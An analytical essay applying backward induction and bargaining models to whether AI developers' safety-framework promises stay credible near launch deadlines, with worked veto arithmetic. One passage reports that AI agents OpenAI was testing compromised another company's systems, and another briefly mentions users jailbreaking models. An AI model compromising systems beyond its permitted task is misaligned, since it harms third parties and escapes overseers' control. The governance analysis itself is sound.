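# Backward induction and the safety commitments AI developers can keep near a launch deadline

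## Safety promises and launch dates

Backward induction is a method for solving a game with a known end. One finds the best choice at the last move, takes it as settled, finds the best choice at the move before it, and so on back to the start. In bargaining, this reasoning can undermine threats. If only one offer remains and a player would be worse off rejecting it than accepting it, an opponent who can work this out should ignore her earlier warnings that she would reject it.

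Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises that can run into the same difficulty. A developer promises that if a new model turns out to be dangerous in some specified way, it will hold the model back until certain safeguards are ready. Suppose the model is dangerous in that way, and the safeguards are not ready by the launch date. Waiting would immediately lose the company revenue, and perhaps its lead over a competitor, while the consequences of breaking the promise are harder to predict. If the people who decide stand to lose more by waiting than by breaking the promise, then the promise was weak from the day the company made it, even if the company was sincere.

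Game theorists derived the bargaining result for abstract players dividing a sum of money. Its application to AI developers is a hypothesis to test, and the evidence could well contradict it.

### Safety frameworks and if-then promises

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to take a safety step, or to hold back a model until that step is complete. Most such commitments appear in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of model ability to safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

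These promises usually take the form that Karnofsky (2024) described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or even development if it needs more time to prepare them. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called the capability threshold.

In his worked example, if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, then the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who holds them may be able to undo its training to refuse.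 A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

This arrangement does not guarantee that the safeguards will be ready on time, because a company can choose its launch date but not when its researchers will solve an open problem. When Karnofsky wrote, users could still "jailbreak" models by using certain patterns of dialogue to get around their restrictions. He called reliable refusal an open problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved.

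It is also hard to tell when the "if" condition has been met. A conclusive experiment would give novices a model and some basic equipment and see whether they managed to build and release the weapon, but nobody is going to run it. Developers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in or, far more often, quick tests that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably some way from the threshold, but one that does well might be near it, past it, or merely good at tests. Karnofsky therefore describes a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests show that the threshold is close. This uncertainty matters under deadline pressure because a company that wants to launch may be able to do so without breaking its promise, simply by concluding that the model has not reached the threshold.

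OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of the three areas it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. For a Critical model, it also wants safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

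Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with narrower ones that depend partly on what competitors do.

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision, which is sensible in a field that changes this fast, but it lets companies amend their own promises. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working on an amendment in the summer of 2026. In the breach, AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised another company's systems.

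### Who can stop a launch

Somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and somebody has to be able to stop the launch if they are not. The person or body with the power to stop a launch is called a veto-holder. It may be a board, a safety officer or a government, and it is not always the one that judges the safeguards.

At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model that might cross a threshold. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the people closest to the evidence can object to a launch, but the power to stop it belongs to executives who are also responsible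 for the company's revenue.

Anthropic gives its safety official more formal power. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still in force in early December, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments and on the deployment plans that follow from them. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must themselves approve the risk report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that the company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The two people who apply the rule at the deadline can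 therefore also propose a different rule, though they cannot adopt one by themselves.

Outside assessors mostly cannot stop a launch, but they have some useful influence because they can make it more embarrassing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, including METR, would work on its premises as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic commits to getting outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. It is still working toward completing these reviews before the board and the Trust look at the reports, so a critical review could arrive after the decision it criticises.

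Governments can enforce safety commitments where the law allows. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but legislators have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Californian statute, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. A duty to comply attaches legal consequences to breaking a commitment, but it does not let an official forbid a launch, as a veto would. The legal duty need not cover everything a company has promised. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for its obligations in California and Europe, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

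### The ultimatum game

The simplest bargain with a last round is the ultimatum game, which Heifetz (2012) describes in *Backward induction*, a chapter of a game theory textbook. One player receives a sum of money and must offer part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, she gets that part and the first player keeps the rest. If she refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $2. The responder can accept, which leaves the proposer with $8, or refuse, in which case neither gets anything. She cannot make a counteroffer or come back to bargain later. Her only bargaining power is her ability to destroy the deal, and using it costs her $2.

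If the responder announces before the offer that she will refuse anything under $5, and the proposer believes her, he does best to offer $5 and she never has to refuse. Neither could gain by changing plans alone, so their plans form a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on a threat she would regret carrying out. Heifetz explains that backward induction excludes equilibria of this sort. For players who care only about their own money, it predicts that the responder will accept almost any offer.

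Heifetz presents the ultimatum game as a key example of the limitations of backward induction, because real people often don't play it as predicted. It would therefore be odd to apply the prediction directly to decisions in a boardroom.

### Threats, promises and the last round

Someone who makes a threat says she will do something the other side dislikes if it acts in a certain way. Someone who makes a promise says she will do something the other side wants. The person who made a promise still has to keep it after it has worked, whereas a person whose threat works never has to carry it out.

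A safety commitment is a promise to the public that the company will not release certain kinds of models without certain safeguards. It is also a threat to everyone inside the company working toward the launch date, because late safeguards will delay the launch. If they believe the threat, they start on the safeguards early, and whoever can veto the launch may never have to do so. If they don't believe it, they may put their effort elsewhere and reach the deadline with the model ready but the safeguards incomplete.

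A threat is credible if its maker would gain by carrying it out when the time came, and a promise is credible if its maker would gain by keeping it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "credible". A safety officer may be honest and entirely serious in January about blocking a launch in June, but her threat is credible in this sense only if she would gain by carrying it out in June.

In the simplest case, two quantities determine whether the company keeps its promise. The delay cost is what the veto-holder loses if the launch waits for the promised safeguard. The breach cost is what the veto-holder loses by letting the company break its promise, whether through legal consequences, damage to reputation or staff departures. Both count losses to the veto-holder, which can differ greatly from the company's losses. For example, a three-month delay might be disastrous for a chief executive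 but not matter to a regulator.

In a bargain with several rounds, a player who refuses an offer may get a better one later, which gives her a reason to refuse apart from anger or principle. She loses that reason in the last round, because no further offer can follow. The ultimatum game has only one round, so the player who receives the offer never has that reason.

### Three questions about the model

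The result about empty threats is a mathematical one that assumes the players care only about their own payoffs, each knows what the other stands to gain, and the last round really is the last. In some respectable theories, one of these assumptions fails and the threat stays credible despite the deadline.

A loosened promise fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Anthropic attributes its own change of policy to a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections carry on, the world could end up less safe. That argument is about rivals and would apply even with no launch date in sight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of a model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Such a delay doesn't refute the backward induction model, because in that model a veto-holder also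 waits if it would lose little by delaying or a lot by breaking the promise. Telling the explanations apart would take evidence of those potential losses at the time of the decision, which outsiders seldom see.

Developers are in a different position from the players in the ultimatum game. A developer can move its launch date, whereas the responder cannot add a round. It will probably launch another model within the year, to an audience that remembers what it did with this one. The person holding the veto may care about the harm itself, in which case refusing an unsafe launch is no sacrifice and the threat to refuse was always credible. A developer can also withdraw a promise before the deadline to avoid breaking it, which the rules of the ultimatum game do not allow.

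## Solving a bargain that has a last round

### Threats that work only if nobody tests them

In an ultimatum game, the proposer, Bob, offers the responder, Ann, a share of a sum of money, which we set to 1. Ann can get half by threatening to refuse anything less, provided Bob believes her. Game theorists reject this outcome, and writing out each player's strategy helps show why. Bob's strategy is a single number, the share he offers. Ann's strategy must contain an answer to every offer Bob might make, including those he never makes, such as "accept half or more, refuse anything less."

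If one player plans to reject any offer below half and the other offers exactly half, their plans form a Nash equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing plans alone. The same is true if the cut-off is 0.2 or 0.95 and the offer just meets it, so Nash equilibrium alone is almost no help in predicting how the players will divide the money.

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) works through a small version with two indivisible units of a good. The proposer has three possible offers and the responder has eight strategies. Each of the three splits is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, even the one that gives the responder both units. She gets them by planning to reject an even split, although one unit is better than none. In another equilibrium, the proposer asks for both units, the responder plans to reject every offer, and both get nothing.

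These equilibria survive because the Nash test is applied to each strategy only from the start of the game. If Bob is going to offer half, Ann receives the same amount however badly she plans to answer an offer of 0.2. Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, presents the example that the economist Reinhard Selten used to make this point in 1965. Player 1 can end the game at once, in which case both players get 2. Otherwise player 2 chooses whether player 1 gets 3 and she gets 1, or both get 0. By planning to choose 0 for both, she can induce player 1 to end the game, which is what she wants. But if he lets her move anyway, she will prefer 1 to 0, and he can work this out in advance.

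Selten's remedy was the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan is a best choice from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The idea of a non-credible threat was already familiar from Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, but it was hard to formalise, as Kamiński (2017) recounts in *Backward Induction*. In 1975 Selten added a stricter concept, perfect equilibrium, which excludes some unreasonable plans that subgame perfection allows. For a game with a finite number of moves, all visible to both players, backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

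In the ultimatum game, backward induction starts with Ann's reply. She accepts any positive offer because it is better than nothing. Bob can therefore improve on any positive offer by halving it, which leaves only an offer of zero. Ann is then indifferent, but in equilibrium she must accept, because otherwise Bob would have no best offer. This requirement depends on treating money as infinitely divisible. Ozdaglar (2005) notes in *Game Theory* that if the players count in whole cents, there are two subgame-perfect equilibria, one in which Bob offers nothing and one in which he offers a single cent.

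### What the responder gets if she refuses

Ann's position is this bad because refusing leaves her with nothing. Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, solves a version in which the players receive a default split one period later if they fail to agree. Ann then accepts any offer worth at least as much to her as her delayed default share. If that share is 0.5 and she values money one period later at 90% of its face value, she can credibly refuse anything below 0.45, even though Bob's offer is the last.

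A similar calculation applies to political vetoes. Kamiński describes a model, due to Romer and Rosenthal, in which an agenda setter proposes a law and a legislator can only accept it or keep the status quo. Suppose the possible laws are points on a line from 0 to 3. The setter wants 0, the legislator wants 2, the status quo is 3, and each prefers laws closer to the point they want. If the setter proposes 1.5, the legislator would accept, because 1.5 is half a unit from the law she wants and the status quo is a full unit away. She would accept even if she had threatened to veto everything except 2.

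Backward induction predicts that the setter proposes 1, the closest point to his own ideal that she will still accept. Without her veto, he would have chosen 0. But the veto only protects her from results worse than the status quo, and 1 is exactly as far from her ideal as the status quo is. How much a last-round veto can achieve depends on how bad the outcome is for its holder if she uses it.

### Alternating offers

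Most bargains allow a counteroffer. In 1972 the economist Ingolf Ståhl analysed bargains with a fixed number of rounds, in which the players take turns to propose and a refusal in the last round leaves both with nothing. A payoff is worth less the later it arrives, so the model uses a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. If d is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

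Suppose there are two rounds, with Bob proposing in the first and Ann in the second. The second round is an ultimatum game in which Ann makes the offer, so she would take everything. In the first round, the prospect of getting everything one round later is worth 0.9 to her. She will refuse any first-round offer below 0.9, so Bob's best choice is to offer exactly 0.9 and keep 0.1.

With a third round added, Bob proposes first and last. If Ann refuses his first offer, she becomes the first proposer in a two-round game, where she would keep 0.1. That 0.1 is worth 0.09 to her now, so Bob offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

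The same step works for any number of rounds. Write x(T) for the share that the first proposer keeps when there are T rounds. A responder who refuses becomes the first proposer in a game with T − 1 rounds, which is worth d·x(T−1) to her today. The proposer offers her exactly that amount and keeps the rest:

x(T) = 1 − d·x(T−1), with x(1) = 1.

With d = 0.9, the shares are as follows.

| Rounds | Last proposer | Bob's share (first proposer) | Ann's share |
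|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Ann | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Bob | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Ann | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 5 | Bob | 0.837 | 0.163 |
| No last round | nobody | 0.526 | 0.474 |

The shares swing back and forth because the outcome of a short game depends mostly on who makes the last offer. The swings shrink slowly as the game gets longer. Bob still gets 0.343 with ten rounds and 0.691 with eleven, and his share doesn't stay within a percentage point of its long-run value until the game has 38 rounds.

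In each of these games, the players agree in the first round, but the deadline still determines their terms. Settling well before a deadline therefore does not show that the deadline had no influence on the bargain.

### A bargain with no last round

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved the version in which the players can alternate offers forever. Backward induction has no final move to start from here. But the game looks the same every time Bob is about to propose, which suggests trying a solution in which the proposer always keeps the same share, x. A responder who refuses will keep x as the next proposer, which is worth d·x to her now. The proposer therefore offers her d·x and keeps x = 1 − d·x, so x = 1/(1 + d), or about 0.526 when d = 0.9. Neither player gains by departing from this plan at any single move, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

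Bob keeps a small advantage from going first, which disappears as d approaches 1. If the players differ in patience, the more patient one does better. If Bob's discount factor is a and Ann's is b, Bob gets (1 − b)/(1 − ab). He gets about 0.91 when his discount factor is 0.9 and hers is 0.5, but only 0.18 when the two are swapped. In the one-round game, neither discount factor appears in the solution, because patience helps a player hold out for a later offer and there isn't one.

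A long finite game has nearly the same outcome as an endless one only if waiting until the end would lose much of the money's value. Without discounting, the player who makes the last offer gets everything, however many rounds come first, because she can refuse every earlier offer without losing anything. The result is similar when the players exchange offers quickly before a fixed deadline, because little value is lost between rounds. With d = 0.999, Bob gets 99.5% of the money in an eleven-round game, where he proposes last, but only about 0.5% in a ten-round game, where Ann proposes last.

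*Ståhl's bargaining model* (Sjöström, 1991) studies a version in which a fair coin decides who proposes in each round. When the players are dividing a sum of money, each can expect half of it before the last toss. One round earlier, the responder can therefore credibly refuse anything below half of d, or 0.45 when d is 0.9. If she refuses and then loses the last toss, she can no longer credibly refuse any offer. Her preferences and the amount of money are the same in both rounds, and she has lost only the prospect of another round.

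### When a refusal is credible

Before the last round, a responder can credibly threaten to refuse any offer below her discounted continuation value, which is what she expects to get if the game goes on, adjusted for the delay. A threat to refuse an offer above that value is not credible. This makes precise the common advice that a negotiator needs an alternative, since the responder's alternative here is the rest of the game.

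Ann's bargaining position can improve as the deadline approaches. In the four-round game with d = 0.9, she responds in the first and third rounds and makes the last offer. She can credibly hold out for 0.819 in the first round and 0.9 in the third. Bob can hold out for 0.09 in the second round and nothing in the fourth.

A player who can only accept or refuse offers does much worse. Suppose Bob makes every offer. Ann gets nothing in the last round. Refusing in the second-to-last round would only take her to the last one, so Bob can offer her nothing then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even a hundred chances to refuse wouldn't help Ann, because she never gets to make an offer.

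Ann also gets nothing without a deadline, as long as a later payoff is worth less to her than an immediate one. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by letting M be the most that Ann could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. If she refuses an offer, she can get at most M one round later, which is worth d·M now. Bob therefore never needs to offer more than d·M, so M cannot be larger than d·M. Since d is less than 1, M must be zero.

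The result changes if there is no last round and the players lose nothing by waiting. Ann can then insist on 0.7 forever, and if Bob expects her to, he can do no better than offer it. Any division of the money can be an equilibrium, and so can permanent disagreement. If the players discount future money, Ann's insistence on 0.7 fails because Bob can offer slightly less today, and she would rather accept that than wait for 0.7. So a player who can only approve or refuse needs something outside the sequence of offers to make her refusal effective, such as an acceptable default or the ability to wait without loss.

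### What the solution assumes

The players must know when the game ends. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a finite game as suitable when people are fully aware of the last period, and an infinite one as suitable when they believe after each period that another will follow. The choice therefore depends on what the players believe about the deadline. Ann may have good reason to refuse a supposedly final offer if she thinks there is a fair chance that a better one will follow.

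The solution also assumes that players care only about how much money they get and when. Osborne and Rubinstein add that a player does not suffer from accepting an offer worse than one she has already rejected. Real people often do reject low offers, but this need not be a failure of backward induction. If the humiliation of accepting a low offer is as bad for Ann as losing 0.3, backward induction predicts that she will refuse anything below 0.3. An experimenter who expected her to accept was wrong about her payoff. This defence is reasonable, but the payoffs have to come from evidence other than the refusal itself. If an analyst can add a new motive after every surprising refusal, the theory no longer predicts anything.

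Each player must also know the other's payoffs. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences*, relaxed this assumption by making the first player unsure which of two types the second player is. The outcome then depends on the first player's initial beliefs about the second player's type. In other models, this kind of uncertainty lets a player profit from a reputation for toughness.

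Each side must also act as a single person with one set of preferences. If Ann is a committee, it makes little sense to ask whether "she" would be better off refusing until we know who has the deciding vote and what that person stands to lose.

Finally, Ann must be free to change her mind. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a Nash equilibrium with an empty threat is a sensible prediction if the player making the threat cannot reconsider it. Kamiński's examples of irreversible commitments include the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would automatically answer a nuclear attack by destroying all life, and Hernán Cortés burning his ships so that his men could not retreat. AI developers have mostly kept the ability to reconsider, since all the safety frameworks METR compared allow for revision.

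### The dispute over long chains

Backward induction seems like common sense in a game with two moves. In longer games it can lead to conclusions many people find absurd, and game theorists have argued for decades about whether rational players would follow it.

The usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, with three turns each. Whoever continues loses $1, and the other player gains $2. If both always continue, each ends up with $3. But at the last turn the second player gets $4 by stopping and $3 by continuing, so she stops. Expecting this, the first player would stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player stops at the start and both get nothing.

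People seldom play this way. Kamiński writes that he first demonstrated the game to his students with ten rounds and real dollars, but soon found that three rounds were enough to make the point and cost him less.

Aumann (1995), in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, proved that the backward-induction outcome follows if the players' rationality is common knowledge. Rationality is common knowledge when every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. The theorem applies to games in which players can see all earlier moves.

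The standard objection to backward induction concerns what the second player should think if the first player does not stop. Backward induction predicts that he will stop at his next turn, but it also predicted that he would stop at his first turn, and he didn't. If she stops now, she gets $2. If she continues, she gets $1 if he stops at his next turn, but if he continues, she can then stop and get $3. Continuing is therefore the better choice if she thinks he is more likely than not to continue again, which is a reasonable thing to think about someone who has just continued. And if he can foresee that she will reason like this, he may have good reason to continue in the first place.

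Ken Binmore has pressed this objection since 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from its premises, but argues that the model leaves out how people respond to irrational moves, which a theory of the game must describe even if rational players never make them. A rational player keeps to the predicted path because of what would happen if he left it, and if he did leave it, the others ought to take that into account as evidence that he was irrational. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that some sequences of moves would destroy the players' shared belief in one another's rationality, which the argument relies on.

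Aumann regards the objection as unsound, but *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) also gives a proof that avoids it, at least for that game. His earlier theorem assumed that players would choose rationally even at points they know they will never reach. The later one assumes only that they choose rationally at the points they do reach, and that this is common knowledge when play begins. If the last point that play could reach under this assumption were not the first move, the player moving just before it would know that the game would go no further than the next turn. That player would do better to stop at once, so continuing would contradict the assumption of rationality. Play must therefore end at the first move.

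This answers the complaint about hypothetical moves, but Aumann warns that the proof still requires knowledge in the sense of absolute certainty, and that assigning a probability of 1 is not enough. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, report that backward induction does not follow from probability 1 alone. Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of words. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that Aumann's theorem and an apparently opposite result by Robert Stalnaker are both true because they interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

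The critics seem to be right about the practical point. A player who has just seen an opponent do something the theory ruled out would be unwise to keep trusting the theory to predict that opponent's next move.

### How little the last step needs

The result about last-round threats doesn't depend on who wins this argument. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, worked out the weakest assumption about rationality that guarantees backward induction in games where no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. Under this assumption, which they call forward knowledge of rationality, each player must be rational and must know that later players will be rational and will have the same kind of knowledge about the players after them. Nobody needs to know anything about the rationality of earlier players, and Balkenborg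 and Winter suggest that the contradictions come from this backward-looking knowledge.

Backward induction requires stronger assumptions about what the players know in longer games. A five-round bargain has ten moves, five offers and five replies, so the prediction that Bob will keep 0.837 depends on many layers of knowledge about what each player knows about later moves. The ultimatum game has only two moves. Bob must be rational and know that Ann is too. Ann moves last, so she need only prefer more money to less, and it doesn't matter to her whether Bob made his offer rationally or by mistake.

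The difficulty can appear with as few as two rounds, because each player then moves twice. With d = 0.9, the theory predicts that Bob will open by offering Ann 0.9. If he offers 0.3 instead, the theory implies that Ann should refuse and claim everything in the second round, because Bob will then accept an offer of zero. But Bob has already departed from the theory. If Ann now suspects that he would hold out for 0.7 in the second round, refusing is worth only 0.27 to her, and she should take the 0.3. Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, makes the same distinction, seeking a theory of rational play that yields the backward-induction outcome when everyone moves only once but does not force it when someone moves more than once.

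The figures for several rounds are therefore much less certain than the claim about the last reply. The credibility of Ann's final threat depends only on whether she gets more by refusing than by accepting. An empty threat may still work if Bob doesn't know her payoffs.

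## A launch decision written as a last-round bargain

Treating an AI launch as the last round of a bargain requires deciding who is in Ann's position, what she can refuse, and what she would lose with each choice. Nobody appears to have published a model that does this for AI developers, so the application here combines a textbook result with made-up numbers.

The nearest published model is probably the game in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which points out that existing safety frameworks cover whether to deploy a model but not when. In the game, a lab has a system that would help both attackers and defenders, and it can give defenders access first. It weighs the protection this provides against the cost of delaying the general release. But the game assumes that the lab will stick to a release window it commits to in advance, whereas with a company's safety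 promise, the doubt is whether the company will keep it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses commitment problems, but those that arise between AI agents.

### Who proposes and who can refuse

In the most natural version, a company's product leaders propose to launch on the planned date with the safeguards in whatever state they have reached, and an internal veto-holder, such as a safety officer or a board, says yes or no. This resembles the ultimatum game because the veto-holder usually responds to launch plans rather than writing them. The resemblance is weaker if the chief executive holds the veto, because he or she may well have approved the launch date.

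In another version, the developer proposes and an outsider responds. An outside tester with no legal powers can only raise another party's breach cost, by publishing a critical review. The same is true of the auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord provides for audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

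A government that can block a launch has a real veto. It bears little of the company's lost revenue if it refuses, but delay may still harm its interests. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that American policymakers fear slowing down alone would give China the lead.

The last version has only one party, a company that makes a promise in January and whose managers must decide in June whether to keep it. The promise does not enforce itself, so the managers are the responders, and the "offer" is the chance to launch on time. They have no one to haggle with, but the final comparison is the same. This is probably the closest description of a purely voluntary commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no external body could object or impose consequences.

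One launch can involve all of these bargains, and they can have different outcomes. A board might give in and allow a launch that a regulator would block.

### When a veto is credible

Suppose that launching on time is worth V to the veto-holder, and launching late with the promised safeguards is worth W. If she lets the launch go ahead without them, she also expects to bear some added harm, H, and she pays the breach cost, B. She therefore gets V − H − B by giving way and W by refusing. Refusing is at least as good for her when W ≥ V − H − B. The difference V − W is the delay cost, D, so the condition for a credible veto is

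H + B ≥ D.

In words, the added expected harm to the veto-holder plus the breach cost must at least equal the delay cost. If the two sides are equal, she is indifferent and could do either.

Suppose a launch is worth 100 to her on time and 85 a month late. Launching without the safeguards carries a 2% chance of an accident that would reduce her payoff by 300, which is an expected loss of 6. If the breach cost is 4, giving way leaves her with 100 − 6 − 4 = 90, and refusing leaves her with 85. She is better off by 5 if she gives way, so she would not use her veto.

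If the breach cost is 12 instead, giving way leaves her with only 82, so she would refuse. Product leaders who can do the arithmetic would know this.

She may still not get the full safeguards, because the product leaders only have to make giving way as good for her as waiting, which means raising her payoff by 3. If they can have partial safeguards ready by the launch date that cut the expected harm from 6 to 3, she gets 100 − 3 − 12 = 85 and no longer gains by refusing. Like an agenda setter facing a legislator's veto, they offer the least she will accept, so even with a credible veto she gets half of the promised reduction in harm.

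Even this may be generous, because it assumes that the company incurs the full breach cost for a partial breach. If outsiders are more forgiving, and the breach cost falls in proportion to the work completed, then safeguards that remove only a sixth of the harm would be enough. The remaining harm of 5 and breach cost of 10 would add up to 15.

Whether the veto is credible depends on the length of the delay as much as on the size of the penalty. If the launch loses half a unit of value each day, the veto is credible for delays of up to 20 days with a breach cost of 4, and up to 36 days with a breach cost of 12. These limits treat the harm as a risk the company takes at the moment of release, such as the theft of the model's weights. If the harm instead builds up for as long as the model runs unprotected, and the company could add the safeguards later, the limit with a breach cost of 4 is only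 about 13 days. The same veto-holder could therefore sensibly insist on waiting two weeks for some last tests but give way on a defence that needs another half a year.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, and the public hints about them are rough. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis, gives a benchmark lead a half-life of six to twelve months, which would mean that a month's delay uses up about 6% to 11% of the lead. But it adds that switching costs do not fade this way, because customers have built Anthropic's coding tool deep into their own systems. A month's delay might therefore lose a company much less than its benchmark lead suggests. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026) addresses the breach cost when he calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. In the same answer, he tells investors to watch whether stronger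 safeguards could slow its product releases. These are the two sides of the inequality, but he does not say which is larger.

### How a launch differs from an ultimatum

Refusing a launch usually postpones it, whereas refusing an ultimatum destroys the money. In the example, the veto-holder still has 85 out of 100 after she refuses. If refusing destroyed the launch's whole value, her delay cost would be 100, and no plausible breach cost would make her veto credible. Unless its value depends on being first, a launch is therefore more like a bargain with a decent default, and on this point the ultimatum game makes safety vetoes look weaker than they are.

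Launch dates can also move, so the "last round" may not be the last, but this gives the veto-holder only limited help. Suppose the safeguards need three more months, each month of delay costs her 15, the breach cost is 12, and she can change her mind every month. If the safeguards were one month away, she would wait, because waiting would cost 15 and save her 18. If they were two months away, waiting for them would cost 30, so she would let the launch go ahead. With three months left, she can foresee that she would give in a month later, so she gives in immediately rather than lose another 15 by refusing.

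But if the engineers are too optimistic and tell her every month that they need just one more, she refuses every time and ends up losing 45 to avoid a loss of 18.

There may also be a limit to how far a date can move. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that can justify delaying the leading developer only for as long as a rival would need to catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that catching up would take about a year.

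The model is probably least realistic in how it treats harm. The accident in the example costs the veto-holder 300, but an AI accident that is bad for a company could be far worse for everyone else. If it cost society 30,000, the expected harm of launching without the safeguards would be 600, against a delay cost of 15. The veto-holder would still count only her own expected loss of 6, and with a breach cost of 4 she would still give way. Her giving way is therefore not evidence that the launch was a good idea.

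Economists who model AI competition usually assume this gap. In Gan's model of racing labs, each lab bears only part of the risk it adds by moving faster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account. But a safety officer who cares about strangers may take into account much more of the harm than her own share.

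A company can often avoid the penalty for breaking its promise by amending the promise before the deadline. If an early amendment brings a loss of 2 in bad publicity, the company compares 6 + 2 with 15, and the loss of 12 from an open breach no longer matters.

A penalty deters less when a breach might go unnoticed. If outsiders have a one in three chance of finding out, a penalty of 12 becomes an expected penalty of 4, and the veto is again an empty threat. The easiest way to hide a breach is to decide that the model never reached the capability threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls,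 but he wanted to remove that pressure.

### A race between developers

Anthropic said it loosened its promise because of competition. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), gives the standard model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winning team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike one another's success.

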